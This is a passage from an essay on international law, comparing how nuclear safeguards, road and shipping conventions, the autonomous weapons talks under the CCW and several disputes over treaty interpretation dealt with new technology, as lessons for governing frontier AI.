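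The Board also reinterpreted the duty to provide design information "as early as possible before nuclear material is introduced" into a new facility. In practice, states had been able to wait until about six months before the material arrived. The Board decided that the phrase required them to report as soon as they decided to build, and the agency began changing its detailed arrangements with each state.

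Such readings had a precedent. Older agreements forbade the use of certain items for "any military purpose", which left room to argue that a nuclear explosion to dig a canal was allowed. In 1974 the Board accepted the Director General's view that the phrase excluded every nuclear explosive, because nobody could technically tell a peaceful one from a weapon. A few states expressed reservations. According to Rockwood, every agreement of this type since 1975 has expressly banned nuclear explosives, so the new text came about a year after the interpretation.

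The 1992 interpretations soon met resistance. The Board had reaffirmed that the agency could request special inspections beyond the routine ones, and in February 1993 the agency sought access to two sites in North Korea. North Korea refused and announced the next month that it would leave the treaty. In 2003 Iran accepted the new, earlier deadline for submitting design information, but in 2007 it declared that it was returning to the old one. The agency replied that a state could not do this alone. Two years later Iran disclosed an enrichment plant at Fordow that it had been building without telling the inspectors. Iran's government could say that it had only returned to an accepted reading of the text, which it could not have said if the agreement had set an explicit deadline.

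### What the old agreements allowed

In December 1993 the IAEA's staff began a broader reform called Programme 93+2, named for its starting year and planned length of two years. They proposed measures, tested them with the help of volunteer governments, and worked out the legal basis for each. In 1995 they divided the measures into Part 1, which they thought existing agreements allowed, and Part 2, which needed further authority from each state. The table draws on the legal evaluation in the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1996).

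| Subject | Allowed by existing agreements | Only with a new protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Samples of dust, soil or water that may contain nuclear traces | Wherever inspectors already had access | Elsewhere in the country |
| Inspections without notice | At strategic points in nuclear facilities | Anywhere else on the site |
| Information about sites | Early designs, accounting records and details of closed plants | A description of nearly every building on a nuclear site |
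| Information about research | Projects that use nuclear material | Related projects that do not |
| Information about industry | Few details | Uranium mines, and factories that make items such as enrichment centrifuges |
| Trade in nuclear equipment | Voluntary reports | Compulsory reports |

The treatment of environmental samples shows how the staff decided what the old agreements allowed. A swab can reveal enrichment or reprocessing that a state has concealed, but the technique was new to routine inspections. The old agreements did not mention it, but they let the agency use new technology, so inspectors could swab surfaces in any room they were already entitled to enter. They could not swab a factory that held no nuclear material, because they had no right to enter it.

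The staff did not always push existing law as far as they could. They thought the old agreements might already oblige states to provide some of the information about exempted nuclear material, but they put the whole subject in Part 2 because they thought that was the better approach. They also included a few lines in the proposals to ensure that the new powers would not limit the agency's existing rights, including its right to special inspections. The IAEA's lawyers were therefore already familiar with Dias and Sagoo's worry that asking for a new rule might weaken an old one.

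In June 1995 the Board took note of the plan to carry out the Part 1 measures. Rockwood regards this as agreement with the staff's legal interpretation. The staff collected their first baseline samples at two facilities in early 1996. But even measures that needed no new authority depended on cooperation. In December 1995 the agency sent a questionnaire to 59 states and two regional organisations, asking for replies by the end of February. By the end of July it had received 25.

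Part 2 needed negotiation, and a committee open to all member states began work on a draft protocol in July 1996, with 61 states attending. Some governments worried about trade secrets, and others about constitutional limits on searching private property. The staff's draft allowed for both concerns. A state that could not grant access to certain private premises would have to satisfy the agency in some other way. On 15 May 1997 the Board approved the Model Additional Protocol, which each state could then sign with the agency.

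### Twenty-eight years of signatures

Australia's additional protocol entered into force in December 1997. By June 2025, 144 states had one in force and 47 states with safeguards agreements did not, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025). Guinea and Somalia followed in 2026. The Board approved a protocol for Algeria in 2004 and Algeria signed it in 2018, but it was still not in force at the end of 2024, according to the IAEA's *Conclusion of Additional Protocols* (2024).

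The holdouts include states with important nuclear plans. Brazil has no protocol, and Iran signed one in 2003 but never ratified it. A planned nuclear agreement between the United States and Saudi Arabia does not require one either, although the IAEA's chief called its inspection provisions "very satisfactory" (Murphy, *IAEA chief says planned US-Saudi nuclear deal 'very satisfactory' on inspections*, Reuters, November 2026).

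Supporters have tried to make the protocol a general standard without getting every state to sign it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026) describes safeguards agreements together with additional protocols as the current verification standard under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries in the Non-Aligned Movement reply that governments must not turn voluntary undertakings into legal obligations, according to Hiroshima for Peace, a disarmament site. The Non-Aligned countries have the better legal argument, because the treaty requires each state to accept safeguards but does not mention the protocol, which dates from 1997.

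Even a small change can take decades when each state has to consent to it. Countries with very little nuclear material can make a simpler agreement with the agency, and the original standard text of that agreement suspended most inspections. In 2005 the Board decided this was a weakness and revised the text, which a country can adopt by exchanging letters with the agency. Twenty years later, 13 states still used the original text, and the agency had stopped drawing conclusions about whether their nuclear material remained in peaceful use.

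### How long each route took

| Problem | Taken up | Interpretation | New text in effect | States bound by the new text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver assistance, 1968 convention | By 2014 | No formal reading | 2016 | More than 80 |
| Driverless cars, 1968 convention | By 2016 | 2016 (tests) and 2018 (resolution) | 2022 | More than 80, except any that objected |
| Driverless cars, 1949 convention | By 2016 | 2016 and 2018 | Never | None |
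| Autonomous ships | 2018 | 2021 (review) and 2022 (the master) | Voluntary code in 2026, mandatory code planned for 2032 | None yet |
| Hidden nuclear activity | 1991 | 1992 and 1995 | From 1997, state by state | 144 by June 2025 |

The table dates each problem from when officials began to act on it, though engineers usually knew of it earlier. Interpretation was still faster than writing new rules in most rows. The IAEA's Board reached its first interpretations within about a year of the discoveries in Iraq, while the first protocol took six years. IMO officials agreed on the role of the master four years into their work, and a binding code would take another ten years.

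But the interpretations in the table did less than the new texts. The road safety resolution and the IMO's understanding about the master are not binding. The 1992 and 1995 readings had an advantage over new text because they applied to every state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement, including those that later refused the protocol, though they did not give inspectors access to centrifuge factories that held no nuclear material.

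The road, shipping and nuclear bodies all moved faster than the talks on autonomous weapons, which have gone on for more than a decade without a treaty. The bodies were permanent institutions with clear mandates, and most of the governments involved wanted a result.

### Vague words, new duties and easy amendments

The nuclear case suggests that officials first reinterpret the old text where it is vague, but that reinterpretation is not enough when they need new access or want to impose new duties. For example, "as early as possible" could mean six months before the material arrives or the day a government decides to build, but no phrase in the old agreements could be read as requiring states to report their exports of equipment.

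The early reporting of designs fits less well, because the Board's interpretation gave states a more demanding duty than they had ever performed. But states already had to send the same information to the same agency, only later, so the interpretation did not create a new kind of report. Interpretation can evidently go quite far in changing the timing or thoroughness of an existing duty. Iran's retreat in 2007 suggests that states can abandon a duty extended in this way more easily than one written into the treaty text.

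The 1968 road convention does not fit the pattern, because its parties amended the text in 2014, two years before the forum agreed on how to interpret it for tests. European governments took the control rules seriously enough to want a firm legal basis, and amendment was easy because silence counted as consent. The United States and Japan were bound by the 1949 convention, which also uses the word "driver" but had no amendment in force, so they relied on interpretation to allow cars without a driver at the wheel. The amendment procedure explains this difference better than the vagueness of the text does.

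In shipping, many of the words were flexible, and the joint working group interpreted "master" to include a person on shore. The Maritime Safety Committee still chose new text, because too many rules needed interpreting at once. This objection is stronger for frontier AI, because governments would have to interpret treaties on weapons, crime, human rights and trade that different institutions oversee, whereas the IMO oversaw all the shipping treaties it was interpreting.

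The road and shipping reforms also removed obstacles to products that companies in influential countries wanted to sell. A government that disliked driverless cars could ban them from its own roads and lost nothing when other countries allowed them. The nuclear reforms exposed states to more scrutiny. They are the better guide to frontier AI because most of what safety researchers want would restrict developers or let outsiders examine their work. Of the 144 states with additional protocols, 138 had comprehensive safeguards agreements, and most of those had already renounced nuclear weapons. Governments competing to build the most capable models have made no comparable commitment.

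Interpretation did not weaken the push for new text at the IAEA. The staff began the Part 1 measures while governments were still discussing Part 2, and the Board approved the protocol less than two years after it took note of Part 1. This is good evidence that governments can start with existing law and still agree on a treaty, although the shock of Iraq gave them an unusually strong motive. The parties to the 1949 road convention had no such motive, and the amendment no longer mattered much to them once a loose reading allowed them to do what they wanted.

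Dias and Sagoo recommend a study of existing law, and the IMO's review and Programme 93+2 are models for it. The IMO's reviewers had a fixed list of treaties and four possible answers, so their study had a clear end point, and the two main committees finished in about three years. The IAEA's staff took roughly eighteen months to sort their measures. They also tried the disputed techniques first, and in the trials they found traces of a reprocessing plant 30 kilometres away. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) concludes from five security agreements that AI governance bodies will need strong technical expertise of their own. The governments that negotiated the additional protocol could rely on such expertise and had the test results.

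The IAEA could reinterpret its powers because it already had inspectors, laboratories and a right to enter nuclear facilities. No agency has a comparable right to enter a data centre and check what developers are training there. A similar exercise for frontier AI would therefore have no right of inspection to extend, and would identify few measures that existing law already allows.

How quickly a treaty can be amended depends on the procedure its drafters chose. If an AI treaty treated silence as consent to changes in its technical annexes, governments could update a computing threshold in about eighteen months once they had agreed on the new number. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a simplified procedure for changing parts of its annexes, but not its articles. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, an amendment needs acceptance by a majority of the parties and then binds only those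 that accept it. The parties to that convention therefore have a strong reason to prefer reinterpreting the treaty to amending it, whatever their position on AI.

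## What the talks on autonomous weapons show

Since 2014 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty, have discussed weapons that choose and attack targets without further human intervention. They have tried to agree on how the existing laws of war apply to these weapons while arguing over whether to negotiate new rules. In November 2026 they agreed to continue both discussions for two more years.

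### Rules written for people who make decisions

No government in the talks claims that autonomous weapons are exempt from the laws of war, in which three rules govern attacks:

- Distinction means that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objectives, not at civilians.
- Proportionality forbids an attack if the harm that the attackers expect to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
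- Precautions are practical steps, such as verifying the target and calling off an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty with more than 170 parties, contains all three. The United States, India and Israel have not joined it, but the basic rules bind them as customary law.

Article 36 of the Protocol applies before any fighting starts. A state that develops or acquires a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state conducts its own review and does not have to publish the result.

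The drafters wrote these rules with human decision-makers in mind. Article 57, on precautions, applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and proportionality depends on what those people expect and anticipate. If a weapon picks its own target, a person may make the last decision hours before the strike and choose only an area and a type of object. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that users probably "will not know who or what will be struck, or when and where".

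Reinterpreting existing treaties can address part of the problem with autonomous weapons. If launching an autonomous weapon counts as deciding on the attack, the person who launches it must know enough about what it will do to judge the likely harm. That reading would rule out any weapon too unpredictable for anyone to make that judgment, and it would require limits on where and for how long a weapon may search for targets.

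León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, an international lawyer, thinks the old rules still fall short. In *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), he describes a Russian drone that killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station. It flew without any link to them, failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering there. He argues that the operators had chosen a category of target rather than a victim. International criminal law normally requires intent, so a prosecutor would struggle to convict anyone.

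His example is strongest on criminal punishment. The people who sent a drone to a petrol station still had to consider the civilians there, and under Additional Protocol I a state answers for what its armed forces do, whether or not a particular soldier intended the deaths. Proof is a harder problem, because when jamming cuts the link, nobody can check afterwards what the drone detected.

### From eleven principles to a draft text

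The CCW is a framework convention whose protocols each deal with a particular kind of weapon. Supporters of a protocol on autonomous weapons often point to the one on blinding lasers, which states adopted in 1995, before any army had used such lasers in war. In May 2026, 111 of the convention's 128 parties were also parties to the blinding lasers protocol.

The parties agreed in 2013 to begin discussions and held informal expert meetings in each of the next three years, according to Digital Watch. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts. Despite the name, its members are government delegations, and it decides by consensus.

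In 2019 the parties endorsed the group's eleven guiding principles. The first is that humanitarian law applies fully to autonomous weapons. Under the others, people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to machines. Weapons should operate within a responsible chain of human command, and states should review new weapons as Article 36 requires. States also agreed to assess risks during design and testing, to guard against theft by terrorists, and not to hamper peaceful uses of the technology.

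The principles are useful evidence of what governments think the law requires. They are not a subsequent agreement on Additional Protocol I, because dozens of the Protocol's parties do not belong to the CCW and some CCW parties never joined it. They also do not settle how much human control is enough, which is the main point in dispute.

The group's later mandates moved slowly towards a text. In 2021 the parties told it to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures", as the GGE on LAWS's *Report of the 2022 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2022) records. In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". Dutch diplomats, who chaired the work, called this wording a "carefully crafted formula" in Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*. It let governments that wanted a treaty work on the same document as those that wanted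 guidance.

The disarmament campaign Reaching Critical Will keeps a collection, *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, that includes both draft articles from Australia, Canada, Japan and others, which base prohibitions on existing humanitarian law, and Pakistan's proposal for a new legal instrument.

The Dutch chair combined the points of agreement in a "rolling text", which the group revised from November 2024 onwards. Delegations accepted its wording only provisionally, on the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus" (GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025)). In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the text was a sufficient basis for negotiations. By September 2026 more than 70 countries supported that view, according to *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) by Automated Decision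 Research, a campaign group's monitoring project.

The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026. The fullest account of it is in 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026), a Japanese news article. States agreed that users should limit the types of target and the duration, area and scale of an operation, and should be able to stop the weapon where feasible. They also agreed on measures against biased data and operators' tendency to trust machines too much. These terms are more specific than the 2019 principles, and they follow from reading the old rules on precautions as duties of the person who launches the weapon.

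The report contains no agreed prohibition. The ICRC complained that the group had only confirmed general principles, and that a ban on weapons with unpredictable effects was no longer in the text despite broad support. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report*, some participants at consultations in early 2026 had already noticed that previously agreed wording on predictability and reliability was missing.

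### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. Less than three weeks earlier, a committee of the UN General Assembly had called on the CCW's parties to move to negotiations, by 163 votes to 5 with 9 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained.

The United States did not object to further talks, and in 2025 it had called the expert group "the best forum for multilateral work" on these weapons. In a paper of 4 November 2026, it argued for a non-binding text, which states could apply without waiting for ratification and revise as technology changed. It saw no proven need for new legal limits and argued that autonomy could reduce the danger to civilians. Russia repeated that existing law already governs these weapons, according to the legal news site Jurist. Israel also opposed binding rules.

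China has taken a middle position. In 2022 it proposed a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, but defined them so narrowly that the ban would cover few real weapons. India has argued that the CCW is the right place for the talks and that a binding instrument would be premature. India voted against the General Assembly's resolution in 2023 but did not vote against the one in October 2026.

The proposals before the conference differed on timing as well as legal force:

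| Proposal or decision | Result | Deadline | Meetings |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama | New protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Proposal in the conference papers | New protocol | Draft in 2028 | 15 days a year |
| Decision adopted | Instrument of undecided legal status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

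The American timetable weakens the argument that non-binding texts are quicker than treaties. The United States wanted two more years to produce a first version of a non-binding text than the seven states wanted for a draft treaty, though ratifying the treaty would have taken up some of that difference.

On the first day, Russia blocked the agenda in a dispute over observers' rights (Arete News, *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty*, 2026). The parties never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure. Midway through the talks, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots published *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Jurist describes the 98 more cautiously as "supporting or open to" negotiating one.

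Magnus Løvold describes the drafting in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026), having followed it for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. A proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 had majority support early in the week. By Thursday evening, delegates had put its main phrases in square brackets to mark disagreement and offered "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate". On Friday the text mentioned a "framework protocol", which puzzled delegates because the CCW is itself a framework with protocols.

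The majority kept making concessions through the night. At about two on Saturday morning the text read "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and its delegation was said to have no instructions to accept any negotiations. By half past three the text no longer included either.

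The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The mandate does not use the word "negotiate" and leaves the instrument's nature open, according to 日本時事新聞, which worked from the adopted final document. The group will examine how existing humanitarian law applies, which measures would help states to carry it out, and whether the law needs codifying or developing. It meets in March and in August and September 2027. In 2028 it must recommend, also by consensus, a legal form for the text, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol.

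### Progress or obstruction

The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" (Ziegler, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, 2026). The group's mandates give this some support, since they have moved from possible measures to elements of an instrument and now to the instrument itself. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, however, saw only permission to keep talking "for the 14th year" (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

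The best argument that the agreed readings are progress is that the main military powers accepted them. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel all belong to the CCW, so each could have blocked the September report. A treaty among willing states would have bound none of them. All five have stayed outside the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, which its supporters negotiated elsewhere after the CCW failed to agree on a ban. 日本時事新聞 makes the same point about Japan, which could end up bound by a protocol that did not bind North Korea, Russia or China.

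But these governments accepted the interpretations partly because they were so general. Russia agreed in 2019 that people must remain responsible for the use of weapons. Its forces could still send an experimental drone to a petrol station in 2026 and say that people were responsible because they had chosen the kind of target.

Russia's position is also hard to explain as a sincere belief that existing law is enough. A government that thinks the law already forbids unpredictable weapons should lose little by writing this down. It might fear that other states would read a written list more broadly than the general rules, but that would be a reason to bargain over the list. Russia instead refused any mention of prohibitions or restrictions, if Løvold's account is right. The Straits Times' *Thorny UN talks on regulating 'killer robots' drag past deadline* (2026), a Reuters report from the last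 day, also describes repeated Russian objections, though the final document does not name the states that objected. Russia's claim that existing law suffices therefore looks mainly like a way to block rules. The charge fits the United States less well, because it offered to write a detailed but non-binding text.

Neither argument would have mattered as much if a majority could decide. Under the CCW's consensus rule, any party can block a decision, including one about procedure. The parties' annual meeting in 2025 lasted 31 minutes and skipped the general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will. The rule also lets a reluctant power block a demanding interpretation of existing law, just as it can block a new treaty. The September report tried to spell out existing law, and it still lost the ban on unpredictable weapons.

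Supporters may be able to get round the veto by using Article 8 of the CCW. A state can propose a protocol in writing, and if at least 65 parties agree, the UN Secretary-General must call a conference open to all states (Stop Killer Robots (2026)). The 98 supporters could probably reach that number. But Article 8 also requires states to adopt a new protocol "in the same manner as this Convention". They adopted the convention by consensus in 1980, so opponents would claim that they still have a veto. Supporters could instead negotiate outside the CCW, as states did for mines, but the main military powers would probably stay away.

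### A weapon and a general-purpose model

The laws of war apply only in connection with armed conflict, and their rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to attacks. Training a frontier model or releasing it to the public is not an attack. Article 36 would require an army that built a frontier model into a weapon to review the weapon, but it places no such duty on a company that sells the same model to the public.

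The talks also leave out many military uses of frontier AI. The September definition excludes systems where the person planning or carrying out an attack chooses the specific target and time. It therefore doesn't cover a language model that sifts intelligence and recommends targets to an officer, even if the officer approves almost every recommendation. Only the general rules apply to the officer's decision.

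Responsibility is also simpler for weapons because soldiers act for their state, so nobody has to ask whether the government supervised a private company carefully enough. Castellanos-Jankiewicz observes that the September report assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the systems, and those companies would be the main subject of any rules on frontier AI.

Limits on frontier training may still be possible even though the talks on autonomous weapons have not produced a treaty. A drone that can choose its own targets may look identical to one that cannot, and a software update can turn one into the other, so inspectors would have great difficulty checking a ban. They would have a better chance of finding the chips and electricity that a large training run needs.

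## Who may decide what a treaty now means

In the Geneva talks, any government could veto an interpretation of the law. Other treaty bodies can decide by vote, and courts and expert committees interpret treaties without asking the parties first. These methods avoid the veto, but critics can object that some of the states concerned never agreed to the result.

A state that ratifies a treaty consents to a text, which in many countries parliament has approved. If diplomats, experts or judges later find a new duty in that text, it binds people even though neither they nor their representatives accepted it. No bill comes before parliament, and the government can often escape the duty only by leaving the whole treaty.

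The usual defense of reinterpreting a treaty is that parties who agree on a new reading are consenting again. They made the treaty and could amend it, so they are entitled to say what it means. This justifies a reading that every party accepts, but not imposing one on a state that the others have outvoted. Even a unanimous reading may come from ministries that never consulted their parliaments.

In 2001, Germany's Federal Constitutional Court considered whether NATO's governments had changed the 1949 North Atlantic Treaty without the German parliament's consent. A left-wing party in the Bundestag complained that they had done so in 1999, when they adopted a Strategic Concept that provided for operations in response to crises outside members' territory. The judges found no amendment and rejected the complaint, but added that a government would infringe parliament's rights if it developed a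 treaty beyond the programme that parliament had approved.

### The Senate and the missile treaty

American senators had a similar quarrel with their president over missile defence. In the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to develop, test or deploy defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile land launchers. In October 1985 the Reagan administration announced that it now interpreted the ban on development and testing as not covering systems that used new physical principles, such as lasers. Reagan hoped to develop such weapons through his Strategic Defense Initiative.

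Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, relied on the treaty's definition of a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, launchers and radars. He also cited an agreed statement that the two countries would discuss limits on future systems that used other principles. This is the reverse of an evolutive reading because it ties the words to the technology of 1972, so later inventions fall outside the ban. A government that wanted to free its AI developers from an old treaty could argue the same way.

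The Senate had approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2. Sam Nunn, who chaired its Armed Services Committee, reviewed the record and concluded in March 1987 that the Nixon administration had told senators the ban covered new technologies too. Congress then wrote limits into a defence law that in effect held the programme to the narrow reading. In May 1988, the Senate approved a treaty on intermediate-range missiles on the condition that a president could not adopt an interpretation different from the one shared with the Senate at the time of approval, unless the Senate approved a new agreement or Congress passed a law.

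Reagan denied that such a condition could reduce his constitutional powers, but the Senate has since declared that the principle applies to all treaties. The Clinton administration returned to the narrow reading in 1993. The Soviet Union had never accepted the broad reading, so it remained one party's opinion.

### Whaling without Japan's vote

The 1946 whaling convention lets a government issue permits to kill whales "for purposes of scientific research". The International Whaling Commission, on which all the parties sit, adopted a moratorium on commercial whaling in 1982, and Japan then began to use the research exception. Japan killed more than 6,700 Antarctic minke whales in the 18 years of its first research programme. Australia sued over the second, which began in 2005.

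In *Whaling in the Antarctic*, Australia argued before the International Court of Justice that the whaling convention allowed researchers to kill whales only when other methods would not work. It relied on the International Whaling Commission's resolutions and guidelines, which it described as a subsequent agreement and subsequent practice. The Court rejected this argument in March 2014 for two reasons. Many of the resolutions had passed without the support of all the parties, and in particular without Japan's, so they did not show agreement. Those adopted by consensus asked governments only to consider whether non-lethal methods were feasible, and did not forbid lethal ones.

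Japan still lost the case. The judges held that the parties have a duty to cooperate with the Commission and so should give "due regard" to its recommendations. They found little sign that Japan had analysed non-lethal methods for its second programme. This contributed to their conclusion, by twelve votes to four, that the programme was not whaling for scientific research, and they ordered Japan to stop it. The recommendations could not change what the treaty meant for Japan, but they affected how the judges assessed its conduct.

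Three-quarters of those voting can also amend the whaling convention's binding schedule, outvoting the rest, but a member that objects in time is exempt, as Japan at first was from the moratorium on commercial whaling. Japan withdrew its objection in 1986, partly under American pressure, according to Australia. In 2019 it left the convention and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters.

### Decisions by conferences

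The International Law Commission drew on the whaling judgment in its 2018 conclusions, which are guidance rather than a treaty. The UN General Assembly's resolution on them, *Subsequent agreements and subsequent practice in relation to the interpretation of treaties* (2018), only "takes note" of the conclusions and brings them to governments' attention.

Conclusion 11 covers conferences at which the parties review or carry out a treaty. The legal effect of their decisions depends first on the treaty and the rules of procedure. Whatever procedure the conference used, a decision counts as a subsequent agreement only so far as it expresses "agreement in substance" on what the treaty means. Many decisions offer governments practical options without trying to interpret the treaty.

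Consensus is not enough to settle what a treaty means, because it usually shows only that no delegation formally objected. In 2002, the president of a meeting of the parties to the biodiversity convention declared a decision on invasive species guidance adopted even though Australia had formally objected. The UN's Legal Counsel later advised that a state can join a consensus and still reject part of the text.

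The parties to the Basel Convention on hazardous waste used a conference decision to much greater effect. In 1995 they had adopted an amendment to ban exports of such waste from richer countries to poorer ones, but they could not agree on how many ratifications it needed. The convention required three-quarters of the parties "who accepted" it, which could mean the parties in 1995 or the larger membership of later years. In 2011 the conference decided by consensus that the phrase referred to the parties at the time of adoption. Delegates had debated whether this needed a formal amendment, and Japan recorded that it accepted the reading "only in this particular instance". The ban took effect in 2019. Reluctant governments could accept the decision more easily because it concerned procedure and left every party free not to ratify the ban.

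### Eighty-five votes on aerosolised drugs

In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and the US government says 129 hostages died. The Chemical Weapons Convention permits toxic chemicals for certain purposes, including law enforcement. Governments disagreed for years about whether this allowed police to spray drugs that act on the central nervous system, such as fentanyl. CBW Events, which reports on the convention's meetings, observed that the treaty's ambiguous terms "are not there by accident".

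Australia, Switzerland and the United States led an effort to settle the question. In a passage quoted in Dando's (2020) lecture slides, supporters argued that a decision would impose no new obligations and would only clarify what the convention already prohibited. Russia wanted an extensive study first, including agreed definitions of the main terms.

On 1 December 2021, the conference of the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention voted 85 to 10 to adopt a decision that the aerosolised use of central nervous system-acting chemicals "is understood to be inconsistent with law enforcement purposes" (OPCW, *Understanding Regarding the Aerosolised Use of Central Nervous System-Acting Chemicals*, 2021). The vote count is the US State Department's, as reported in Lokmat Times' *Nations vote 85-10 for ban on developing Aerosol nerve agents*. Fifty-two states sponsored the decision, according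 to the OPCW (2021), which administers the convention.

This easily exceeded the two-thirds majority of those voting that the convention requires when consensus fails. But fewer than half of the organisation's 193 members voted in favour, and 98 abstained or did not vote. The State of Palestine (2021) said it had abstained "as a matter of principle" and did not oppose efforts to prohibit such use. TASS reported that Russia's envoy said the decision ran counter to the convention and did not specify which of about 10,000 substances it covered.

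The State Department said the decision recorded the parties' "shared understanding", but ten of them had just voted against it. Under the reasoning in the whaling case, it therefore cannot be a subsequent agreement. The Commission's conclusion 11 does not cover it either, because this conference is an organ of an international organisation. Such bodies fall under conclusion 12, under which an organisation's practice in applying its founding treaty may contribute to interpreting that treaty.

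The decision's supporters have a better argument from the convention itself. Every party accepted a treaty that lets the conference decide "any questions, matters or issues" related to it by less than unanimity. Parties have therefore consented to the procedure, though Russia disputes that they consented to being outvoted on what the treaty prohibits. Because the understanding rests on the current state of science, the conference sensibly asked its scientific advisers to keep the subject under review.

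### Three governments correct their arbitrators

The North American Free Trade Agreement let investors from one member country bring arbitration claims against another. Article 1105 promised them treatment in accordance with international law, including "fair and equitable treatment". In April 2001, a tribunal hearing a claim against Canada by the American timber company Pope & Talbot held that this entitled investors to fairness beyond what customary international law required. On 31 July, the three governments' trade ministers, sitting as the agreement's Free Trade Commission, issued notes of interpretation under which Article 1105 required no more than the customary minimum.

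The Pope & Talbot tribunal still had to decide on damages. In May 2002 it wrote that, if it had to choose, it would call the notes an amendment rather than an interpretation. It avoided the choice by finding that Canada had fallen below even the lower standard, and awarded the company less than half a million US dollars.

Later tribunals accepted the notes. In *ADF v. United States* (2003), the arbitrators thought no source could be more authoritative than a joint statement by all the parties. The tribunal in *Mondev v. United States* (2002) also followed the notes, but reasoned that the customary minimum standard had risen since the 1920s, so investors kept some of the protection the ministers seemed to have removed.

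Critics were troubled that the three governments were also the defendants in these cases. Robert Jennings, a former president of the ICJ who gave an opinion for the Canadian company Methanex, thought it improper for the governments to intervene while the company's claim was pending. The governments' strong reply was that the three legislatures had approved the agreement with the clause that made such interpretations binding on tribunals, and that the investors had brought their claims under the same text.

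### The right to strike

Conclusion 13 concerns expert bodies, whose members serve in a personal capacity rather than as government representatives. An expert body's reading of a treaty is not an agreement between the parties, though it may prompt one. Under the same conclusion, a state's silence about that reading may not be presumed to mean acceptance.

The ICJ considered similar ideas in 2026. A 1948 International Labour Organization (ILO) convention protects workers' freedom to form unions, and 158 countries have ratified it, according to the law firm Fasken's bulletin *International Court Confirms a “Right to Strike” but Leaves Open Key Questions* (2026). The convention never mentions strikes. The ILO's Committee of Experts, which reviews how countries apply its conventions, suggested in 1959 that a ban on strikes might conflict with the text. By 1992 the committee interpreted the unions'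 right to organise their "activities" to include strikes.

Governments, employers and unions run the ILO together. At its 2012 conference the employers' representatives denied that the convention had ever protected strikes, although they had recognised a right to strike for decades, according to the labour law blog OnLabor. Eleven years of internal talks failed to settle the dispute. In 2023 the ILO's governing body referred it to the ICJ over the objections of the employers and several member states, according to Leiden Law Blog.

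In *Right to Strike under ILO Convention No. 87*, an opinion of 21 May 2026, the International Court of Justice held by ten votes to four that the convention protects the right to strike. The judges treated the ILO's supervisory bodies with respect but held that the bodies' pronouncements are not in themselves subsequent practice of the parties. A "significant majority" of the parties had accepted the bodies' reading, but some had openly opposed it, and Bangladesh, Costa Rica, Japan and Switzerland still did so when they took part in the case. The judges held that this opposition ruled out agreement among the parties on that reading.

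The judges instead reasoned that strikes fall within the ordinary meaning of "activities" and that protecting them suits the convention's purpose. They then turned to the two UN human rights covenants of 1966, one of which expressly protects the right to strike. Almost every party to the ILO convention has joined both covenants. The judges reasoned that when states have adopted a rule this widely, one can presume that all parties to the other treaty implicitly accept it. They also checked the four parties that had joined neither covenant. Three had made statements or changed laws in ways consistent with the right to strike, and the fourth, Saint Lucia, had never objected.

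The judges then turned to supplementary means of interpretation, which confirmed the conclusion they had already reached. They gave "great weight" to the supervisory bodies' pronouncements, while repeating that they were not obliged to follow them, and took the majority's practice into account.

The judges were inconsistent about how much agreement they required. They declined to rely on subsequent practice because four governments openly opposed it, yet a few pages later they found a "common understanding" among all the parties, including those four. Pradhan (2026), in *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, a post on Völkerrechtsblog, supports the outcome but argues that the judges needed stronger reasons that respected state consent. The opinion also leaves open the content and limits of the right to strike, so governments can still disagree about most strikes. The ILO's governing body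 was due to consider the opinion in November 2026, according to Third World Network.

### Joint readings and majority readings

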